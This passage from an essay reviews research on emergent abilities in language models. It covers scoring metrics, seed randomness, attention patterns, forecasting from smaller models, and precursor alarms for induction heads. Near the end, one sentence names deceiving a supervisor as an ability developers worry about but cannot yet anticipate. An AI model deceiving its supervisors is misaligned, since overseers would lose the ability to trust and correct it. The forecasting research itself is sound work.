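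Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The addition results showed the familiar jump when only exact answers counted. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement looked smooth. They also used more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers. This is easy to miss in a small test, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually get none right in a test of a hundred.

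"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the reported emergent abilities came. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. The researchers also produced a jump in networks that compress and reconstruct pictures. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

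In terms of Henle's definition, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the predictor better evidence, which now includes how nearly right the answers are, and a better theory, which includes the rule p^L. An ability that was emergent relative to the scores alone may not be emergent relative to this evidence and theory. The argument also shows that absence from small models does not make an ability unpredictable. If p is rising steadily, one may be able to foresee a good score that no smaller model has come close to. Wei and colleagues' wording implies otherwise when they write that such abilities are absent from small models and "thus they cannot be predicted" by extrapolation.

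Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after the largest model existed, so the smoothness does not show that its scores could have been forecast. Wei and colleagues had measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still at chance, but this did not tell them at what scale the scores would rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens are not independent, and say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments do not address that question, because they compare models of different sizes, and neither a smooth curve nor a jump in the scores shows how a whole relates to its parts.

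### Thresholds that survive a smoother score

One reply is that people want exact answers. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. By their count only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance hardly distinguishes easy questions from hard ones and is only weakly related to exact match. These are good reasons not to measure arithmetic by edit distance. They don't show that the underlying progress is sudden, but they weaken the claim that it is predictable, because a forecast of a smooth quantity is useful only if one can convert it into the score people care about.

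Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which BIG-Bench results count as jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the gap between the best and worst scores by the median step from one model to the next, and looked for values above 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, although most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump.

The more important reply is that some abilities appear abruptly even when the scoring is smooth. The early examples are mixed. Wei and colleagues found jumps under partial-credit scores in four tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. But translation is usually scored with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference text, and Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is discontinuous. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because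 it contains no four-word sequence.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve benchmarks throughout training. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The number 2.2 depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so it does not carry over to other models. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the right option, which varies smoothly, and still found the threshold.

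Models of different sizes with the same loss also got about the same scores. Du and colleagues therefore propose to define emergent abilities by loss instead of scale, as those that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. This fixes the problem of the better-trained small model as long as the training text stays the same, but it may not work when the text changes. Berti and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

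Berti and colleagues describe the scores in this experiment as improving abruptly after the threshold, but Du and colleagues write that they climb gradually. The curve bends upward without jumping. A forecaster who extended the flat part would still miss the improvement, so an ability can be hard to predict without being sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues had treated sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergent abilities, but these results show much more unpredictability than sharpness.

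The clearest evidence against explaining emergence purely by the choice of metric comes from a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, which the survey also describes. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the models learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds appeared in the loss, which Schaeffer and colleagues assume changes smoothly.

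Other results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Sun and Wang analysed the scores of 1,186 openly available models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on another six, and found no sharp transition on any of them. But if different kinds of model improve suddenly at different sizes, the average over thousands of them may still rise gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the argument about metrics, but reports that several continuous measures of a small model changed abruptly at the same point during training. That result concerns change during training, not differences between models of different sizes. Zhao and colleagues attribute some jumps to differences between random seeds.

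The dispute has therefore narrowed but is not over. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases, and that nobody yet knows which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed ability survives changes of metric, test questions and prompt, and whether there is a mechanism behind it.

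There is still no agreed definition of emergent ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches the 2022 definition and notes that researchers dispute whether the abilities appear suddenly. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) define emergent intelligence by what happens to a model's performance as its data, size and training steps all go to infinity. On their account, networks built like GPT-2 show emergent intelligence and networks built like GPT-1 do not. Their definition doesn't require a sudden jump in benchmark scores. Real models can only approximate the limit, as with Butterfield's boiling water.

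### A simpler description inside the network

Some researchers think emergence should not be judged by scores, whatever the shape of the curve. An early example is *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), which argues that determining whether a new capability has emerged requires examining what the network has learned to represent. The average loss may look smooth because the network is acquiring several capabilities at once.

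In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) give a general account of emergence. They argue that it requires a new description of the system that uses far fewer variables and still predicts what the system will do. The change need not be abrupt or surprising. For example, a physicist can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure, density and velocity, without following any of the molecules. Given these quantities, the details of the molecules add almost nothing to the prediction, so the paper says the new description "screens off" those details. It calls such a description coarse-grained, citing Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on automata.

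They also give an example of a sudden jump in performance without emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop, and then work perfectly. Nobody needs a new kind of description to understand that change.

Language models pose a further difficulty, which Krakauer and colleagues explain by distinguishing "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. In physics and chemistry, complex structure comes out of simple components that follow simple rules. Quartz, for instance, produces a voltage when squeezed, although no one designed its atoms to do that. In brains, economies and language models, a great deal of structure goes in from the environment, and learning adjusts each component individually. Training may therefore have built an impressive ability piece by piece. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone can never establish emergence in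 a language model, and that to establish it researchers have to find the coarse-grained variables inside the network.

Suppose, for example, that researchers found a handful of variables inside GPT-3 that stood for the digits and carries in an addition problem, and could predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, from those variables alone. GPT-3's ability to add would then be a good candidate for emergence, even if its scores had risen smoothly. It would not be a good candidate if the model had memorised thousands of separate sums, even if its scores had jumped.

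Krakauer and colleagues' own candidate is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to have formed an internal representation of the board, although it had never seen one. This isn't emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense, because it didn't involve scaling up a model. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious about this example. A later study suggested that the representation was a large collection of rules of thumb, which is hardly a compact description, and they consider the evidence weak that the network uses it to choose its moves.

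This account has more in common with Butterfield's than with Broad's or Henle's, because it does not require either kind of unpredictability for emergence. A good coarse-grained description makes a system easier to predict. The account is harder to apply than one based on scores, and Krakauer and colleagues do not say where learning ends and programming begins. They say we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it into the network, but their examples of knowledge-in emergence include properties that evolution or learning produced. Researchers could still search for a compact description without settling this.

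They cited the survey by Berti and colleagues as an example of how discussions of language models overlook all this. A later revision of the survey adopts their criterion, which requires that a simple circuit track the ability, that interfering with the circuit change the behaviour, and that the circuit make the network's other details irrelevant. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been tested this way.

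### Havlík's defence of emergent abilities

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík also wants a definition based on what happens inside the network, but he thinks that the abilities of language models clearly qualify as emergent. He objects that Wei and colleagues' definition describes only the outward appearance of emergence. If people had only ever built very large models, they would have no small models to compare them with, and so could not call any ability emergent under that definition, even though the models would have the same abilities for the same reasons.

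In his own view, an ability is emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can deduce it from the behaviour of individual neurons. Each neuron does simple arithmetic that engineers understand completely. The ability to recognise a cat is spread across many neurons, and no single one has it. Changing the metric doesn't affect whether an ability is emergent in this sense, and one that improves smoothly can be just as emergent as one that jumps.

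Havlík answers another sceptical argument in the same way. In 2024, Lu and colleagues tested models on 22 tasks and found that, without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two. They concluded that the supposed emergent abilities were a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Havlík replies that a prompt is just an input, and that the network still produces the response. This is a fair point about where the ability resides. But if Lu and colleagues are right, many apparently separate surprises have the same source, which matters a good deal for predicting new ones.

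The weakness of Havlík's argument is the phrase "individual neurons". Broad and Nagel both allowed the premises of a deduction to include the arrangement of the parts, which in a neural network includes the weights. Given the weights, one can deduce every answer by running the network. The deduction fails if the weights are left out, but nobody can deduce that a pocket calculator adds from the behaviour of a single transistor either. Havlík could say that calculators are emergent as well, but this would bring him close to Lewes, who had to accept that every real effect is an emergent.

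Havlík also appeals to Bedau and suggests that the only way to find out what a network will be able to do is to train it. This claim concerns how abilities arise, so it is closer to historical unpredictability than to the claim about neurons. He supports it with a finding that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can affect the trained network as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. This sensitivity makes it hopeless to predict individual weights, but abilities need not be equally unpredictable. Du and colleagues' models had different sizes, and so entirely different weights, yet those with the same loss got about the same scores.

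If someone found a compact mechanism for addition inside a language model, Krakauer and colleagues would therefore see it as the evidence of emergence that has mostly been missing. But Havlík says that a mechanistic explanation of emergence is "not a satisfactory goal", because he does not believe that anyone could work out the general ability of the whole from a detailed account of each neuron's activity.

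## Forecasting when a specified ability will appear

A forecaster doesn't need to define "emergent" if someone has named an ability and fixed a test for it. The forecaster then has to predict how large a model must be to pass the test, or how long its developers must train it, and both depend partly on chance.

### The same model with different seeds

Most graphs of ability against scale show a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed. In one experiment, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. A graph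 with one run per size may therefore climb steadily or jump, depending on which seed is plotted.

A gradual change in the odds of a successful run can therefore look like a sudden change in ability. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%. If 30% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% succeed at the next, the mean score rises from about 31% to 56%, but the median score rises from 5% to 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 42% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like an emergent ability. There is also a 12% chance of a success followed by a failure, which looks as if the larger model has lost the ability. In the remaining cases the score does not change.

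In the addition experiment, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose fairly smoothly at the sizes where the most common score jumped. But the first successes appeared abruptly. No run succeeded below a certain size, and just above it a cluster of runs did, although most still failed. No one-layer model learned to add the longer numbers, whatever its width. The ability does seem to require a minimum model size, but that size is well below the one at which a typical run first shows it. When a smaller model appears to lack the ability, the reason may only be that nobody trained it enough times.

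The mean does not always change smoothly either. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same answer as moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, so the models could learn either rule. Test sentences showed which rule each model had learned. As they added text that favoured the correct rule, the mean score jumped from near zero to about 80%. With six-layer models and plenty of such text, most runs scored 100% and a few scored 0%.

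Exact-match scoring can create jumps, as the dispute over metrics showed, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether it had created the clusters. For addition, they replaced exact match with a measure that varies smoothly, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and the runs still formed two clusters.

Because training a large model from scratch dozens of times was too expensive, they made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an openly available model with half a billion parameters. In each copy, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with different random numbers. They then trained the copies on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies formed two clusters, one scoring close to zero and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The split also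 appeared in the loss on the answers, but not in the loss on the training text as a whole. A version with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture, scored around or above the guessing level every time.

This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. The copies in the low cluster had mostly failed to give their answers in the required format, so the seeds affected format more than knowledge. All 80 copies also shared most of their starting parameters, so full training runs might vary more or less than these did. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) had earlier compared five full runs and found that the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, but that these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs. Some sudden changes probably depend on the seed much more than others.

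When an ability depends on the random seed, a company that plans to train one large model can at best forecast the probability that the model will have it. Estimating that probability takes many training runs. If the ability appears in six runs out of ten, the true probability could easily be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

### Attention patterns and abrupt learning

A transformer uses many components called attention heads to process text. For each token, a head gives a weight to every token up to that point and passes on information mainly from those with the largest weights. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights it gives for a particular text.

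In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how these patterns change when a model acquires an ability. They used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at many points during training. They studied ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, a model given the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8 should predict that 9 comes next. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The training step at which the ability appeared also varied between seeds, though larger models acquired it earlier on average.

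Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Probability is a smooth measure, so the scoring rule did not cause the jump. At the same time, several attention heads stopped spreading their weights almost evenly and settled into clear patterns. For example, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy.

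To test whether the patterns mattered, the researchers ran the checkpoint from just before the jump with its parameters unchanged, but made some of its heads use the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. The rest of the earlier network could therefore already do most of what the task required once these heads had the later attention patterns. The results were similar for other simple tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

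The experiment makes the ability partly deducible from the parts. Anyone with all the parameters could already deduce each checkpoint's answer by running it, but the experiment gives a shorter explanation, in which a few attention patterns account for most of the difference between failure and success. This is closer to the compact description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, although the researchers chose the 16 heads by trying each one and keeping those that helped most with a given prompt.

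The researchers could make the ability appear one checkpoint earlier only because they could copy patterns from the later checkpoint. Someone watching the original run would not have had those patterns at the time, so being able to do this does not make the ability foreseeable.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to explain why the patterns appear so abruptly. They trained a small transformer on sequences of 16 random bits followed by 16 more, each of which was 1 if an odd number of three particular earlier bits were 1. The model had to discover which three bits mattered for each position. Finding only two of them doesn't help, because the third flips the answer half the time, so the loss barely falls until the model has found all three. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped each time the model found the right bits for another position. When the researchers biased the attention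 heads towards the correct bits from the start, the model learned the whole task almost at once.

The search gets harder as the text gets longer. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, but 4,960 from 32. With 32 bits, models almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps, unless each answer depended on only one bit or on all of them. A similar problem appeared when models were trained to predict cellular automata, in which a cell's next state depends on only three neighbouring cells. With rows of 512 cells, a model made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned quickly once the researchers biased its attention towards the right neighbours.

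These tasks are simple, and the Pythia models in the study are tiny by current standards. It is still unknown whether missing attention patterns also delay more complex abilities in much larger models.

### Forecasting from smaller models

A developer who wants to predict what a larger model will be able to do before paying to train it has to rely on results from smaller models. But the smaller models may all score zero, or no better than guessing. In 2024, three research groups proposed ways around this problem.

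Hu and colleagues measured rare successes more finely by letting a small model try each question until it succeeded, instead of asking it only once. They used the number of attempts to estimate its chance of success.

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one with 200 million succeeds once in 1,000. On Schaeffer and colleagues' account of long answers, the chance of success is e^(−S), where S is the total loss on the answer and shrinks by the same proportion each time the model doubles in size. Here S falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If that rate continues, a model with 6.4 billion parameters will succeed about 19% of the time, even though both small models would have scored zero on an ordinary test. Before training a 2.4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues used this kind of extrapolation to forecast how well it would write computer code,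 and their forecast was very close. They also found tasks on which success rose faster than the usual scaling formula allows. The method does not help with multiple-choice tests, because guessing alone gets many answers right.

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models, which means training them further on examples of the task, and found that this shifts the jump in performance to smaller models. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data and used how far the jump moved to estimate where it would occur without fine-tuning. On some benchmarks, they could correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would do better than chance. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models may be large enough to have the ability but see too few examples of it in ordinary training text.

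Ruan and colleagues used benchmark scores from about a hundred public models instead of training new ones. They found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences between the models, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these factors to a particular ability. A model's position on the flat early part of the curve gives some idea of how far it is from the steep part, even if its score on that ability is still at chance. They called the results observational scaling laws.

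Later work suggests that simple curves often don't fit. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that scores plotted against a simple function of the loss were close to a straight line for only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, followed no clear trend, varied too much to show one, or suddenly improved.

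Seemingly minor choices also changed the trend. Researchers often compare training datasets by which gives better scores at the same loss, which requires measuring the loss on a common text. On one reading-comprehension task, changing that text reversed which dataset looked better. Scores on a test of common-sense questions improved steadily in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. In a third case, the trend seemed to be missing only because the models had too narrow a range of losses.

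The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, and a loosely fitting curve may still be good enough for a rough forecast. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better measurement may solve some of the problems. Random seeds may cause others. If runs with different seeds fall into two clusters and researchers train only one model per size, scores will jump up and down even if the chance of success rises steadily with size.

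### When the training method changes

Extending a curve from smaller models to a larger one assumes that developers will train the larger one in much the same way. Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 show how much can change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, kept out of their training. The losses were measured after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

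*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), plots the losses of 13 models against their release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A forecast made at the end of 2025 by extending the old trend would have been badly wrong within months, although that trend had held for more than three years.

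This does not refute scaling laws, which hold for a given method of training, while the METR graph relates loss to the calendar. A trend over time can break because a company spends more, finds a better method, or does both. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that mostly public information explains the break. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. If so, the slow period was as unusual as the fast one, and neither period's slope is a good guide to 2027.

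The graph may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions concerns that the data do not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. He doubts the second concern but notes that the sample of code was small.

Training methods have improved a great deal over a longer period. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025, with the same limit on computing power. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and better model designs and training settings helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. A forecaster in 2019 who fitted a curve to that year's models would also have needed to predict these improvements.

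Small experiments may not reveal how much a new method will help. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some methods do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a change multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A curve fitted to small runs with the new method could therefore give wrong predictions for large runs even if the method stayed the same.

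Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would miss the effect of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. They scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

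Loss can apparently also depart from its trend when capability does not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports that two general measures of capability stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A forecaster who had foreseen the break in the loss might have wrongly expected a matching break in capability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would go with which level of loss.

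### A date for each training configuration

Forecasting within a single training run avoids some of these difficulties, because the model's size and training method are fixed. Most such work concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Zachary Blount" has occurred once and "Zachary" then appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Blount". This can work even for names that did not appear in the training data.

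Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether one can tell before training when these heads will form. They found that the answer depends mainly on two settings. The batch size B is the number of passages that the model processes before each update of its parameters, and the context size C is the number of tokens in each passage. Their formula for the number of updates before induction heads form is

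U = T / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where T is a constant, about 574,000. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of text. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35%. The number of parameters made no significant difference for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

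The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986, but the predictions ranged so widely that individual ones could still be fairly inaccurate.

For Pythia, which used batches of 1,024 passages with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about 820 million tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found almost no sign of induction heads in five Pythia models after 1.07 billion tokens, and strong ones at the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion. The two papers define the starting point differently, but the formula's estimate seems to be too early by at least a quarter.

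All five Pythia models acquired induction heads between the same two checkpoints, which fits the claim that size makes little difference. It fits less well with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models learn to repeat a sequence earlier on average. Perhaps the heads form at about the same time in all five, but smaller models take longer to use them well enough to give the right token the highest probability.

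Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all, by varying how often a token recurred in the training text and how reliably the same token followed it. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often the first token recurred. The heads also did not form in ordinary text when the context was 16 tokens or shorter.

The formula gives one date for each configuration, so it cannot distinguish between runs that differ only in their seed. Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three seeds each and found that the dates varied little between seeds. But predicting whether a particular run will be early or late requires examining the model's internals.

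### An alarm during the run

Loss is not much help in predicting when a specified ability will appear. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden advances are frequent during training, but that averaging everything into a single loss value hides them. Howe instead looked for a precursor, a part of the mechanism that forms before the ability does.

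Induction usually takes two steps. A head in an early layer, called a previous-token head, marks each token with the one before it, so the first "Blount" is marked with "Zachary". When "Zachary" appears again, a head in a later layer finds the token with that mark, "Blount", and copies it. The previous-token head is the precursor because the later head needs its marks to find the right token.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same configuration but different seeds. The models learned to copy repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. An alarm went off when the score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. Its median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the steps needed to learn copying, and the order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order in which the runs learned to copy. An alarm based on the training loss matched the order equally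 well, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it was happening.

Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. For example, an alarm at step 5,500 meant the ability should appear between steps 6,325 and 6,625. In all 15 of the other runs, the ability appeared within the forecast interval. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new runs. Its forecasts were correct in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 out of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

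A fixed number of steps worked only while training went at about the same pace. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters, more than doubled the lead time. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm usually went off about 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appeared. Howe therefore replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and the ability appeared within it in all five runs of a third blind test. The new interval is much less precise, spanning 1,375 steps instead of 300 for an alarm at step 5,500.

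To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability, some on text without repetition and others with only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. Previous-token heads formed there because they helped with this prediction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn to copy.

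Howe had also prepared a combined alarm, which additionally required some early improvement in the model's copying. It gave no false alarms in those ten runs, and in runs where the model did learn to copy, the median lead time was 1,900 steps. But ten runs is a small sample, and an alarm that wrongly went off a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of giving no false alarms in all ten.

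Some other warning signs can be used without knowing the mechanism. In 2026 Hennick and Corlouer proposed one based on a quantity similar to heat capacity in physics, and applied it to four kinds of sudden change in neural networks. This is closer to critical slowing down, and if it works it could apply to many more abilities than a previous-token head can. But Howe points out that they did not report lead times or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to judge how useful it would be for forecasting. Howe tried a different general-purpose signal on networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but failed on new runs because it had largely been detecting changes Howe made to the training rather than the approach of the ability.

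### Abilities without a known precursor

Howe's forecasts concern one simple ability in small networks, and the runs in the blind tests differed from the earlier ones in only one or two respects at a time. The precursor also appears before the ability in public models from the Pythia and OLMo families. One OLMo model had a previous-token head after a billion tokens but could not yet copy. However, public checkpoints are usually too far apart to show exactly when an ability arrives, and Howe had only one run per configuration from these families, so he could not use them to test forecasts for individual seeds.

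Researchers knew which head to watch because they had already analysed models that could do induction, so they could not have chosen it this way before the first such model existed. For most of the abilities that worry developers, nobody knows a precursor, and finding one may require a model that already has the ability. Developers could then watch for that precursor in later models, much as people who have smelled ammonia once can predict the smell of the next bottle.

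Companies that train the largest models cannot afford dozens of runs to measure lead times and false alarms. Howe suggests that they could remove whatever an ability depends on from the training data of some models, and check that those models don't trigger the alarm. For induction, that means removing repetition. For an ability such as deceiving a supervisor, it is much less clear what they would have to remove.

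## Unforeseen behaviour and the record of AI forecasters

Watching for a precursor, such as the attention head that forms before copying, works only for an ability that someone has already thought of. To learn how well people foresee new behaviour in general, we have to compare what they expected with what happened. Memory is a poor guide to what they expected, because people who know an outcome tend to misremember their expectations. For example, on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses over the next few days. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction", and Xiaolei Wu had expected such a day, but "maybe something like one year later". Both described their expectations after seeing the results.

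A recorded forecast avoids this problem because it fixes the question, the deadline and the probability before anyone knows the answer. It still shows only what people expected, not what their evidence would have supported, so if every forecaster misses, that is evidence of historical unpredictability but not proof. One correct forecast made for sound reasons is enough to show that an event was foreseeable.

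Recorded forecasts exist only for things that somebody has described, so we can measure forecasters' errors, in years or percentage points, only on those things. A forecaster with an excellent record on benchmarks may be as surprised as everyone else when a model does something that nobody had described.

### Mathematics benchmarks

A 2022 forecasting tournament included 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Language models also did better than most participants expected on three other benchmarks. Across all four questions, the superforecasters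 gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

The same advances in language models lie behind all four misses, so the misses are not independent. General caution about technology doesn't explain them, because the forecasters overestimated carbon removal. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 600,000. The real figure was about 10,000. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend.

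Forecasters did much better in a later survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, with the results at the end of 2025. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
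| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but some respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and that the announcement came during that time.

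Other groups' forecasts on the same question were less accurate. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, 15 forecasters expected 65.7% early in 2025. In October, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* gave a 57% chance that the year would end at 35% or below, and only a 9% chance to the range that contained the result, although they had at least eight more months of evidence than the people in the survey. The accuracy of that one median may therefore be partly luck.

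Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best score on it was about 5%. By 21 December the best score had risen to 18.8%, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the set. A straight line through the two 2025 scores reaches only about 40% by September 2026, while an S-shaped curve, which is more usual for benchmark scores, reaches about 73%. Two points are weak evidence for a forecast, but extrapolating from them with either curve would have correctly predicted a large improvement, though not that almost every problem would be solved.

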